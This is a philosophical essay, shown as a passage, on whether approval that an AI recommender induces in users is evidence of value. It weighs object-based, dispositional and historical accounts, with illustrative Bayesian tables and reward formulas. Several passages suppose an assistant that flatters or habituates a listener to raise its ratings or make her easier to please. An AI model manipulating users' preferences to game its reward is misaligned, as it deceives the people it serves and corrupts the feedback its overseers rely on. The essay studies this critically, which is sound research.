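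Na'aman also proposes that some end states include the path that leads to them. A team can't win a basketball game by getting hold of the trophy, and nobody can have a friend without the history that friendship requires. If fitting recovery from grief is like this, a person who returned to normal without grieving would not have reached it, even if her present state were otherwise identical to that of someone who had grieved. Some steps may also involve other people, as when repairing a relationship requires an apology. In these cases the cause matters because it is one of the steps.

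Na'aman offers this as a preliminary sketch, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a string quartet. Judging the piece excellent doesn't seem to require any particular past, but feeling attached to it, as one might be to a home, perhaps does. The object view is therefore more secure when approval is a judgement of quality than when it is affection. A learner has to distinguish the two in its data. If the listener stops playing the quartet after fifty hearings, her enjoyment may have come to a natural end even though the music is no worse.

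### Whether fit is like truth

Naar doubts that fit is just accurate representation. The mere truth of a proposition doesn't count in favour of believing it, because only evidence does. A person's achievements, however, do count in favour of admiring her. Unfitting emotions also seem to involve a mistake beyond getting the facts wrong. Someone can overrate a saucer of mud without wanting it, and if he comes to want it as well, he makes a second mistake. Naar concludes that fit is a normative relation, in which an object's value supports an emotion or fails to.

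This weakens the object view less than it might seem to. Naar still treats fit as objective, in that it doesn't depend on the evidence a person has. Flattery also doesn't change the features of the quartet that support loving it. The analogy with truth therefore still holds on the point that matters here, that the cause of a response doesn't settle whether it is the right one.

Mason combines the two accounts, so that an emotion fits only if it represents its object accurately and the right kind of reasons support its motivation. Accurate approval can therefore still be unfitting. In one of Mason's examples, Tony correctly sees something as mildly dangerous, but he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. Mason counts his fear as unfitting because it is out of proportion. An assistant could produce approval with the same fault. The listener might correctly judge the quartet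 merely pleasant, yet feel compelled to play it every evening. Her ratings would then be accurate, but a learner that counted her plays would overestimate how good the music is.

Accounts on which fit depends on who is responding pose a more serious threat. Pál-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, also rejects the idea that fit is accurate representation, and argues that emotions express a person's cares, concerns and commitments, and that these help determine whether the emotions fit. If so, a system that changes what someone cares about may also change what it is fitting for her to approve of.

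### How much a persuaded rating is worth

The earlier comparison of explained and flattered listeners showed that approval can be good or poor evidence depending on its origin. A fuller example, again with purely illustrative numbers, adds uninfluenced listeners and those who withhold approval. Suppose that half of all pieces of music have merit. Let a be the probability that a listener approves of a piece that has merit, and b the probability that she approves of one that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a piece has merit, given that she approves of it, is

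0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5b) = a / (a + b).

The table compares uninfluenced approval with two kinds of persuasion.

| How the listener formed her view | a: approves if the piece has merit | b: approves if it has none | Probability of merit if she approves | Probability of merit if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without influence | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Persuasion that works on almost anything | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
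| Persuasion that helps her see merit | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

Both kinds of persuasion convince 95% of listeners when the music is good. Their effects differ only when the music is bad, so a developer who tested them only on good music would see no difference.

When persuasion works on almost anything, approval gives the learner very little evidence of merit. About 26 independent approvals of this kind would provide as much evidence as one uninfluenced approval, and in practice they would rarely be independent, because the same flattery produces them all. A refusal is more informative. If a listener resists persuasion that nearly always succeeds, the probability of merit falls from 0.5 to 0.33, whereas it rises only to 0.51 if she approves.

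Persuasion that helps people see merit, by contrast, makes approval slightly better evidence than an uninfluenced rating. Kahane draws a similar distinction for drugs. A mood enhancer might merely cause good feelings, or it might help a person recognise and respond to what is good in her life.

The learning rule that goes with the object view keeps induced approval but weights it by how far the influence depended on merit. Each approval multiplies the odds that the piece has merit by a/b, where a and b are the values for the kind of influence that occurred. In the example, the multiplier is 4 without influence, about 1.06 for persuasion that works on almost anything, and 4.75 for persuasion that reveals merit. The multiplier could also fall below 1. If flattery won over 60% of listeners to good pieces and 90% of listeners to bad ones, approval would lower the probability of merit to 0.4,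 which would be a case of Klement's anti-reliable process.

The rule requires information about which kind of influence the learner had. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the two kinds of persuasion in the table, whatever the quality of the piece. The average value of b is then 0.55, and approval raises the probability of merit only to about 0.63. Vavova argues more generally that people usually can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them.

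### What the learner must find out

A learner that follows this rule needs a record of what it did to each person, an estimate of how much this changed her approval, and information about how the change differs between good and bad objects.

Estimating the change is harder than keeping the record. The learner can't simply compare people who heard an explanation of the quartet with people who didn't, because it may have explained the piece mainly to those who already liked chamber music.

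Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows how misleading such a comparison can be. In Wang's example, a food-delivery platform lists a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, and half the users prefer each. An expensive new sushi restaurant joins, but nobody orders from it. The platform shows it mostly to sushi lovers. Among users who see it, 90% order from the old sushi restaurant, compared with 10% of those who don't. Nobody's taste has changed, but the new restaurant appears to drive people to its rival.

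Wang proves that any pattern of choices could come from rational people with fixed preferences if the options they see depend on those preferences. But data on how often each list appeared can limit the possibilities. In the example, the data imply that exactly half of all users would choose the old sushi restaurant from the short list and between 45% and 50% would choose it from the long one, so adding the newcomer can't have raised the old restaurant's share. Data from several cities with different tastes can determine the exact figures if the platform uses the same rule everywhere to decide what to show, and bases it only on what it expects each user to choose. A learner that ignores this kind of selection may overestimate its own influence and discount approval that it did nothing to produce.

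Researchers can also measure a system's influence by using chance variation in its behaviour. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that modern AI systems select and generate content partly at random, so ordinary use already contains many tiny experiments. If researchers log two additional pieces of information about each interaction, they can use these experiments to estimate the causal effects of features of the content. For example, if an assistant sometimes explains a quartet and sometimes doesn't, partly by chance, researchers could estimate how much its explanations raise ratings.

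A log of ratings still wouldn't show whether the explanations raise ratings more for good quartets than for bad ones, because it doesn't record merit. Developers could use critics' opinions, ratings from uninfluenced listeners or the same listener's opinion a year later, but these are also forms of approval, with their own causes. Developers could also ask volunteers to rate randomly generated pieces after an equally enthusiastic explanation. If the ratings rose as much as they do for admired quartets, the explanations would probably not be helping people hear merit.

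Repeated exposure is especially hard to interpret because people often don't know what they like until they have tried it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who infers her own preferences from what she has consumed. How much she learns depends on which goods she has usually consumed together, and she learns most when she consumes one good at a time. Someone who can observe both her true preferences and her beliefs about them can choose what she is exposed to, either to help her discover what she likes or to manipulate those beliefs. If the playlist always puts the quartet next to the listener's favourite song, she may credit the quartet with pleasure that came from the song.

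### Whether choices can reveal a bias

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when an observer can tell whether a bias influences a user's choices. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options, each with an unknown probability of success. She learns rationally from the results as she perceives them, but a bias may distort what she perceives. The observer sees only her choices.

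Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then seems to succeed 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and whose options really succeed at the higher rates. Observing more choices doesn't help. In simulations, classifiers that saw as many as 800 choices per user identified the biased users with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. An observer that also saw the real outcomes could tell the two types of user apart.

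That bias is fixed, whereas confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes, and she can get stuck on a poor option permanently. An observer can detect this bias by making the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will abandon it, while a user with a strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it. In simulations, the two types' choices became almost completely distinct after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated which option to try, and after 27 when it waited for the user to pick the option herself. The second method imposed 40% fewer failures on unbiased users.

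These tests can't detect every bias. If a user overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, an observer can't detect her bias by forcing failures, because she sees them as anyone else would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, and which interventions would expose a fixed tendency to mistake failures for successes. Their users were simulated, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real people away. They also think developers should never fabricate outcomes, and should test people only with their consent and when the stakes are low.

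The result about fixed biases is discouraging for cases where a learner has shaped someone's taste. Even if the listener chooses the quartet every evening, her choices may not distinguish a fine piece from a mediocre one that flattery has taught her to overrate. Looking at real outcomes solved the problem in the simulations, where an option succeeds or fails whatever the user thinks of it. Music may offer no such outcome. The listener's increased enjoyment of the quartet is real, and anyone who thinks that this enjoyment makes the quartet good for her will deny that there is any bias left to detect.

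## The view that new approval creates new value

Suppose that two years later the listener still plays the quartet on Sunday mornings and is glad to be someone who enjoys such music. Someone who holds the object view will still ask whether the piece deserves her love. Many others would say that the quartet has become good for her, just as olives become a good present for someone who has learned to like them.

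Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, distinguish changes in people's convictions about value from changes in the values themselves. On the object view, the listener's move from two stars to five can only be a change of conviction. The rival view is that it can also be a change in value, so a learner can make something good for the listener that wasn't good for her before.

### Lewis's dispositional theory

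An account of a property is response-dependent if it explains the property in terms of how people respond. Colour is the usual example. In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, King describes an apple that is red because people experience it as red under normal conditions. Someone who sees it in strange light may get its colour wrong, so the account leaves room for mistakes.

Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, applied the same idea to value. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains the terms. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person vividly imagines what the thing would be like, which is called imaginative acquaintance. "We" refers to the people who share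 the relevant dispositions, which in the extreme case may be only the speaker.

For the listener, then, the quartet is good if she would want to want it once she had a full sense of what living with it was like. It doesn't matter how she acquired this disposition, so approval that an assistant induced counts as much as approval she picked up from her parents' records, provided it passes the same test.

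The test also affects whether we should say the assistant created value or revealed it. If its explanation let her hear the piece properly for the first time, she may have been disposed to love it all along. Her two-star rating was then a mistake about her own dispositions, and the assistant only revealed value. The playlist is more likely to have given her a new disposition, though three months of listening can also acquaint someone with a piece. Flattery may have neither revealed nor created value, if her pleasure would fade once she listened closely.

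Whether the listener's approval is fitting depends on what fit is. King points out that anyone who reduces facts about fit to natural facts ends up with a dispositional theory. On that theory, her approval is fitting because she is disposed to give it under the right conditions, so a learner that produces this disposition makes the approval fitting.

This leaves little room for an error that everyone shares. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes Lewis's claim that values can't differ from what we are disposed to value. Lewis challenged critics to describe in detail something specific that we are disposed to value but that has no value. Svavarsdóttir mentions someone who cares about spotless surroundings but doubts that they have great value, and the listener might have the same doubt about the quartet. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not captured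 our ordinary concept of value, although people could decide to adopt his concept instead.

King makes a similar complaint about beauty. Many normal people in normal conditions can be wrong about what is beautiful, but it would be surprising if they were wrong about what is red. A defender could allow for such errors by adding good sense and freedom from prejudice to the ideal conditions, as David Hume did in the eighteenth century. But good sense is an evaluative notion, so King counts the result as a fittingness theory. Someone who appealed to good sense to rule out flattery would first have to say what good sense in music is.

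### The power to make anything valuable

The main objection is that if settled approval creates value, anyone who can change what people approve of can make anything valuable. On this view, a company with a catalogue of dull music could improve it either by commissioning better pieces or by changing its listeners' tastes, which might be cheaper.

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, discusses the moral version, which is more alarming. Suppose an action is wrong if people in the agent's society at the time would disapprove of it. If a change in the atmosphere led them to approve of torture for fun, it would become permissible. Vallentyne calls this the problem of depraved reactions. *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* likewise appeals to the intuition that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it.

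The view is easier to defend for taste than for morals because a listener who learns to love a dull quartet, unlike a torturer, wrongs nobody. One can therefore consistently hold that new approval creates new value in music but not in morals.

Vallentyne also sets a condition that limits the objection. A plausible account can count only reactions to features of the object, not random reactions or reactions to the surroundings. A listener who would love any piece after the same compliment is reacting to the compliment, so her approval can't count. It could count if she had since come to enjoy the quartet's own harmonies.

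In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a created desire that does have a definite object. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful in themselves, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you all the drug you need, so you will always satisfy the desire at once.

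Over fifty years, you would satisfy more than 18,000 strong desires. If satisfying more desires, weighted by their strength, makes a life go better, then the drug makes you much better off, which is hard to believe. Parfit thinks it more plausible to count only global desires, which concern how one's life goes as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even if the supply never failed.

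Lewis's theory handles the original case in a similar way, because an addict who wants her injection need not want to want it. But a stronger drug could supply the higher desire as well. She would then crave the injection and want to crave it, however vividly she imagined her life. By Lewis's definition the injections would be a value, at least for her, yet she seems to have gained nothing.

The listener's case differs from Parfit's example because the quartet gives the listener hours of enjoyment, while Parfit left pleasure out. His example is good evidence that satisfying a desire somebody has created adds no value by itself, but it doesn't show that enjoyment is worthless when somebody else caused it.

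A defender can also point out that the quartet may be good for her now even if it wasn't good to change her. To judge the change, we need a way to compare lives lived with different values, which Lewis's definition doesn't provide. The real-time objective compares them by adding scores across her changing states of mind. A designer could accept that new approval creates new value without adding scores in this way. The assistant would then play the quartet because she now loves it, but its training would give it no credit for raising her rating.

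So under the learning rule that suits this view, the system serves the approval a person has now, once that approval has settled. It would check that her approval lasts after the influence stops, that she is glad to have it, and that it survives as she gets to know the object well. Unlike the rule for the object view, this rule requires no estimate of how often the same influence would have produced approval of bad music. It is also easier to exploit, since a system that can make her like the quartet may be able to make her glad that she does.

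### Tying value to present responses

Some philosophers reply to the main objection with rigidification, which ties value to the responses people actually have now. Changing those responses later would then not change what is valuable. Vallentyne explains this by analogy with water. We pick out water as the clear stuff that we drink and that fills rivers, but what we pick out is H₂O. If some other clear liquid came to fill the rivers, it wouldn't be water. Likewise, we may pick out certain features as valuable by our present approval, and those features would keep their value even if we later approved of other things instead.

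Let V_t(x) mean that the listener, with the dispositions she has at time t, would value x under ideal conditions. The two formulas are:

- Flexible: x is good for her at time t if and only if V_t(x).
- Rigid: x is good for her at time t if and only if V_now(x), where "now" is the same date whatever t is.

Suppose the assistant starts work in January and the listener gives the quartet five stars in April. The table shows the results of both formulas, with the rigid one calculated twice, first with January as "now" and then with April.

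| What the assistant did | Flexible | Rigid, "now" is January | Rigid, "now" is April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the piece and revealed a disposition she already had | Good for her in both months | Good for her in both months | Good for her in both months |
| Used the playlist to give her a new, lasting disposition | Good for her in April only | Good for her in neither month | Good for her in both months |
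| Flattered her into a liking that close attention would destroy | Good for her in neither month | Good for her in neither month | Good for her in neither month |

The formulas give different results only for the playlist. If "now" means January, the assistant can't make the quartet good for her by giving her a new taste. The January version corresponds to training on her initial values, the flexible formula to real-time reward, and the April version to final reward.

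Vallentyne lists Lewis among the defenders of rigid accounts. In his own summary, Lewis denies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he admits that the theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that they would have been.

The April column shows one reason for unease, because the listener can now apply the same rule, in the same words, and conclude that the quartet is good for her and was good for her even in January, when she disliked it. Vallentyne compares value words in accounts of this kind to "I" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. An assistant that changes her taste can't make what she meant in January false, but it can ensure that she means something else by April, when she may see nothing to regret.

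Vallentyne mentions that tying all later uses of a word to one original use might avoid the problem. But it is hard to see why the tastes of whoever first used the word "good" should bind the listener.

Her tastes in January have no obvious authority either. They came from her parents, her friends and perhaps an earlier recommender. If an outside origin doesn't discredit those tastes, it can't be what discredits her tastes in April. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that response-dependence theorists rarely count all our actual responses. Anyone who prefers her January responses to her April ones needs a reason.

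One possible reason is that people have to judge with the values they have. When we condemn an imagined society that enjoys torture, we rely on our own disapproval because we have nothing else. This describes human judges fairly, but it doesn't settle which date a designer should choose for an assistant that will serve the listener in both months. Another reason is that choosing the date in advance removes the reward for changing her. That is a sensible reason to adopt the rule, but it would be just as sensible if her new taste had created real value.

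Early values can also be a poor guide to a later life. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's cases, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If we assume that vividly imagining that life beforehand wouldn't change his ambition, the flexible formula implies that a poet's life is good for him only while he isn't living it. The rigid formula, with "now" set before the change, implies that it is good for him even while he hates it.

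Vallentyne's main conclusion is that rigid accounts aren't really response-dependent. Suppose that in January the listener is disposed to respond to singable tunes and a steady pulse. On a rigid account, "good for her" then picks out those features, as "water" picks out H₂O, and a piece has them whatever she later feels. Vallentyne therefore classes rigid accounts as a form of objectivism. The argument relies on the assumption that two properties are identical if they necessarily belong to the same things, so a philosopher who distinguishes properties more finely could resist it.

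Even so, rigidification has a serious drawback as a defence of the view that new approval creates new value, because it denies that later approval creates any. The listener can still discover goods that she was already disposed to value. But if she acquires a wholly new taste and enjoys its objects for forty years, the rigid formula with January as "now" doesn't count them as good for her.

### Galbraith, Hayek and wants that suppliers create

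Economists had a similar dispute about consumer goods. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that production itself creates many of the wants it satisfies, through advertising and the example of neighbours. If so, satisfying those wants can't show that the production is worthwhile. Galbraith therefore rejected the idea that rich societies urgently need more production because people still want more goods.

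Galbraith imagined a man who, like Parfit's addict, wakes to a craving every day. Each morning demons give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash, and he has every reason to look for these things. But if, unlike the addict, he had produced the craving himself by cultivating the demons, and satisfying them only stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

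Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people acquire most of their wants from others but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. Innate wants probably extend no further than food, shelter and sex. Nobody felt a need for literature before anyone had produced it. Hayek acquired his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope from others, and schools try to teach such tastes, sometimes with the help of writers. If a want were worthless whenever its supplier had created it, literature, painting and music would all be worthless.

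Galbraith's argument shows that if an assistant gives the listener an appetite for string quartets and then satisfies it, her satisfaction doesn't prove that the assistant has helped her. The relevant comparison is with a life in which she had neither the appetite nor the quartets, and her later ratings don't include that comparison. But Hayek is right that this doesn't make the appetite worthless.

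Hayek's argument shows that a learner shouldn't discount a taste merely because the learner helped to produce it. It doesn't show that the taste is good, or that the learner may produce any taste at all. Hayek also relied on the claim that, in markets, no producer can determine what particular consumers want. Each producer competes with many others, and consumers also learn from one another's example. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants.

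A personal assistant can weaken both protections. It may decide which rival offers the listener sees, and if every listener has a different playlist, she has fewer chances to learn from her neighbours. It can also adjust to each of her reactions, which a television advertiser in 1961 could not do. It is still far from determining her wants. In the song-pricing experiments, the recommendations shifted what people would pay, but much of the price still depended on other causes. Hayek's concession matters more as one system supplies more of what she hears.

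Competition also protects her less when rivals gain from the same change. If ten assistants promote ten different composers, their influences will partly cancel out. But if all ten do better with a listener who is easier to please, they will push her in the same direction, and switching between them won't help. Galbraith's complaint was about production as a whole, so Hayek's point about particular producers answers only part of it.

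Most people would welcome Hayek's schoolteachers but not Galbraith's demons. Both create wants, so that can't be the difference between them.

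## The view that approval counts only if it was formed in the right way

On the historical view, Hayek's schoolteachers differ from Galbraith's demons in how they create wants. A learner may be entitled to act on one listener's approval of a quartet but not on another's, even if both love it equally. The view is mainly about authority, meaning whether acting on a person's attitude respects that person. Its defenders can accept that approval won by flattery is sometimes fitting by luck and that the enjoyment is real, but they deny that such approval shows what the listener herself values.

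### Ann and Beth

The best-known argument for the view uses two cases by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else through years of making her own choices. Her colleague Beth is equally talented and has thought just as carefully about how to live, but she prefers to leave room for other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who secretly replace her values with ones like Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her way of life when she thinks about it. Most people who hear the story feel that Beth, unlike Ann, is not running her own life, at least at first.

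The pair is a problem for any account based only on what is in a person's mind now. Cyr calls such accounts "structuralist" in *Carving a Life From Legacy* (2018). The usual example is Harry Frankfurt's view that, roughly, a person acts freely if she acts on a desire that she wants to act on. But brainwashers can produce both the desire and the wish to act on it, just as the stronger drug did in the objection to Lewis. Frankfurt accepted this. He thought that it doesn't matter what caused a person's desires if she wholeheartedly identifies with them.

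I'd be wrong to lean on Beth too heavily for the quartet.

The brainwashers destroyed overnight the values that Beth had worked out for herself. A playlist that wears down a listener's dislike of one piece works slowly and doesn't destroy values of that kind, so the intuition about Beth only weakly supports the same verdict about the listener.

### Christman's test

John Christman's test specifies which histories undermine an attitude. In the version that Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

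Beth fails this test because she would have fought the brainwashers. We can apply the test to the listener by supposing that she had read the assistant's plans in advance. She would hardly have resisted an explanation of the cello part, but she would probably have resisted flattery, at least once she saw why the assistant was using it. Her reaction to the playlist depends on what she wanted from the music. She would have let it run if she wanted broader tastes, but might have switched it off if she had asked for quiet background music.

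Christman conceded that people can judge a desire differently from the way it developed. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the way he was taught. In his later version, Christman therefore asks whether a person would feel alienated from the attitude itself if she reflected on it in light of its history. If the listener resents the playlist but still loves the quartet, her approval fails the original test and passes the later one.

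The later version is also easier for a manipulator to satisfy. Suppose Beth learns what the dean did and is grateful. She is not alienated from her new values, but she is using those same values to judge them. Christman requires that nothing distort her reflection. This requirement excludes Beth only if we can explain why the brainwashing distorts her judgement now and an ordinary upbringing doesn't distort everyone else's.

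Both versions also depend on what a person would do in imagined circumstances, and Christman admits that irrelevant accidents could affect the answer. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he considers the further worry that such tests assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The listener, for example, may sincerely but mistakenly report that she would never have fallen for flattery.

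### What makes influence manipulative

Robert Noggle's account of manipulation starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a proper state. Beliefs should be true, desires should follow the reasons a person has, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator takes to be their proper state.

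Suppose a man makes his partner feel guilty about seeing her friends. On Noggle's account, he is manipulating her if he thinks she has done nothing wrong. If he sincerely believes she has wronged him, he is making a moral appeal, though perhaps a mistaken one. The account also explains why frightening a friend about a real danger need not be manipulative. Fear is the right emotion in that case, even though it bypasses careful argument.

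Suppose a human friend, who thinks the quartet superb, flatters the listener into loving it. He isn't leading her away from the attitude to the music that he thinks is right, but he may still be manipulating her, because he encourages her to care more about seeming clever than he thinks she should, and to mistake the pleasure of belonging for pleasure in the harmonies. But if he thinks seeming clever matters a great deal, Noggle's account may imply that he isn't manipulating her at all, which seems too lenient.

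A definition of manipulation that relies on the manipulator's opinion about which attitudes are proper is also hard to apply to software. A recommender that has learned by trial and error that flattery raises ratings may have no such opinion. One could use its designers' opinions instead, but they may not know what it has learned to do. The other option is to define manipulation as influence that in fact leads people astray, whatever the manipulator thinks. That definition covers a recommender, but applying it requires knowing which attitudes are proper.

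### Whether the view is circular

What Noggle calls the proper state of an emotion is close to what other philosophers call a fitting emotion. This creates a risk of circularity. If approval is fitting only when no manipulation produced it, and manipulation is influence away from fitting attitudes, then deciding whether approval is fitting requires first deciding whether manipulation produced it, and vice versa.

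Noggle's account avoids the circle because it relies on what the manipulator considers fitting, which is a fact about the manipulator's mind. For a system without opinions about what is fitting, the historical view has to keep authority separate from fit. It can take its standard of fit from elsewhere, perhaps from the view that only the object matters, and use history to decide which approval has authority. This is consistent, but it makes the historical view less independent than it first appears. If a learner can't tell whether the quartet merits five stars, it sometimes can't tell whether it has manipulated someone into giving them.

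A learner won't always need an opinion of the quartet to tell whether approval of it was formed in the right way. The remark that clever people love the quartet appeals to vanity, which is a poor reason for loving any piece of music. False statements about the composer are also a poor basis for approval, whatever the quartet's merits. Slow changes in what sounds pleasant are harder to classify, because they may involve no false belief and no bad reason.

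One could define manipulation without appealing to fit, as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The playlist would then count as manipulation, but so would much of what parents do for small children.

### Habituation as education

Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things, before they fully understand why those things are just. John McDowell develops this idea, arguing that a good upbringing gives a person the habits of attention and feeling she needs to recognise reasons that were already there. Perhaps no argument would have convinced her beforehand.

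If taste works in the same way, the playlist could educate the listener. After three months of hearing the quartet, she might notice how a dissonance prepares the chord that follows, and like the piece partly for that. Or the dissonances might merely have stopped bothering her. Both changes are habituation, and either could lead her to give the piece five stars. One way to tell them apart is to see what else changes. If she has learned to hear the piece, she should mind when the players botch the ending or someone swaps two of its movements, but she may not mind if she has only grown used to the sound.

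This check is imperfect, since someone can learn to make fine distinctions among things of no value. McDowell thinks people can criticise their ethical outlook only from within, revising one part while relying on others, like sailors repairing a ship at sea. A cult member can also say that her eyes have been opened, and we can show that she is wrong only by relying on our own view of what there is to see.

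Agnes Callard describes adults who take part in their own education. She calls someone an aspirant if that person is trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. A student who takes a music class because she suspects she is missing something can't yet listen out of love for the music. Callard calls her reasons proleptic because they rest on a partial grasp of a good that she hopes to understand better later. The student may also need lesser motives to keep going, such as a good grade or her teacher's praise, but she knows that these aren't the real point of listening.

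Unlike Na'aman's claims about duration, Callard's account can distinguish between two listeners whose love of the quartet grew at the same rate. Only one of them asked the assistant to help her learn to enjoy difficult music, so her new taste is partly her own work. Even a little flattery might be acceptable as part of her project if she had agreed to it, much as a student might welcome a teacher's exaggerated praise.

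However, a request to change isn't conclusive, because an assistant could induce the request too. It might make the listener feel that people who don't like quartets are missing out, then wait for her to ask for help.

### The regress

If approval counts only when a person formed it under the guidance of values that were already her own, then those values must also have been formed in the right way, and so must the values that guided their formation. But everyone begins as a small child with no values of her own to guide the formation of her first ones. If the requirement applies at every stage, those first values fail it, and so nobody's approval counts.

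The historical view can stop this regress by requiring only that an attitude lack the wrong kind of history. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025) discusses the same choice for responsibility. Some philosophers imagine a fully formed adult who has just come into existence. If she could be responsible for her first action, then responsibility can't require a past of the right kind, though it might still require the absence of a bad one. A similar rule for approval would accept the values people absorb in childhood unless something like brainwashing produced them.

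This also suits lives with little self-examination. According to a review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Christman thinks a person can be autonomous while living by deep commitments she has never questioned, even if she is unable to give them up.

The negative rule favours whoever influences a person first. If an assistant plays string quartets to a three-year-old, it overrides no settled taste, and she may grow up with nothing to object to. The same playlist would displace an adult's existing preferences. Perhaps children need stricter protection for this reason, but the rule doesn't provide it.

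The reasons behind an attitude can also change after it forms. Many people probably began listening to classical music out of snobbery and came to love it for better reasons. If the flattered listener later learns to follow the cello, it would be odd to keep dismissing her approval because of how it started. So on the historical view, whether approval counts must depend on what sustains it as well as what began it.

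### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*. Her main claim is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because a system could never manipulate anyone and still do harm by keeping people's values as they are.

For Ammann, whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it comes about, which is separate from whether the resulting values are good. Three people in the posts come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender starts supplying a stream of videos about it, and within a few weeks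 Finley is obsessed.

Ammann proposes judging the process by how far the person determines it herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley falls in between. Finley was free to close the app but never set out to like jazz, and the platform may encourage compulsive use. Ammann concludes that self-determination alone can't settle every case.

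The criterion would also forbid imposing some good changes that most people would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless people could somehow opt out. The same restriction guards against worse abuses.

### The same model with a different story

Applying the criterion requires information that a reward function doesn't contain. Many people reject Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories but accept Diana's nudge to exercise, even though these two examples from Carroll and colleagues differ only in their stories. Because the incentive to change the person is the same in both, such an incentive can't by itself make the change illegitimate.

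Carroll and colleagues strengthen the point by imagining a single environment that begins at random with either Bob or Diana. Suppose that the right policy is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. Any general objective that depends only on the shared mathematical structure will then go wrong in at least one case. (Nudging Diana is itself debatable, since it may be paternalistic to disturb someone who wants to rest.)

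One reply is that the model is incomplete and designers should add whatever distinguishes the cases. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that designers could identify all the relevant information and get it from people. A single social media system may influence hobbies, travel plans and political loyalties, each with its own standards.

If someone could supply the missing judgements, the historical view would be easy to write as an objective. Let λ_t be the last state of mind that the person had reached by step t through legitimate changes alone. The system would then maximise

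U = R_λ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_λ_H−1(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H).

Suppose that converting Bob is illegitimate and nudging Diana is legitimate. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −300, because the system scores every step by his original values, and leaving him alone scores 30. Nudging Diana scores −100 once and 100 twice, for a total of 100, and leaving her alone also scores 30. The system would therefore leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, even though the two cases start from the same numbers.

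The main difficulty with this view is deciding which changes in people's approval are legitimate. The system would gain from any manipulation that its designers mistook for education. Even if they classified every change correctly, it would still gain from legitimate changes that made people easier to please. For example, a music service might give honest, illuminating explanations of only the pieces that cost it least to supply.

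### Limits on the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits that don't require a verdict on each influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d measures distance. The sum of these gaps over the whole period may not exceed a budget B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max.

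As an illustration with invented numbers, the listener could rate the quartet in stars each week for 12 weeks. Without the assistant, the rating would stay at two. An explanation would raise it to five in the first week, and so would flattery. The playlist would raise it by a quarter of a star each week until it also reached five.

| Route | Largest gap | Sum of gaps over 12 weeks | Largest rise in one week |
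|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 3 | 36 | 3 |
| Playlist | 3 | 19.5 | 0.25 |
| Flattery | 3 | 36 | 3 |

With a budget of 20, only the playlist passes. The limit rules out both the explanation and the flattery, and allows the one route that gives the listener nothing to think about. In the thirteenth week the playlist would fail too, even though her taste had stopped changing, because the sum grows as long as the gap lasts.

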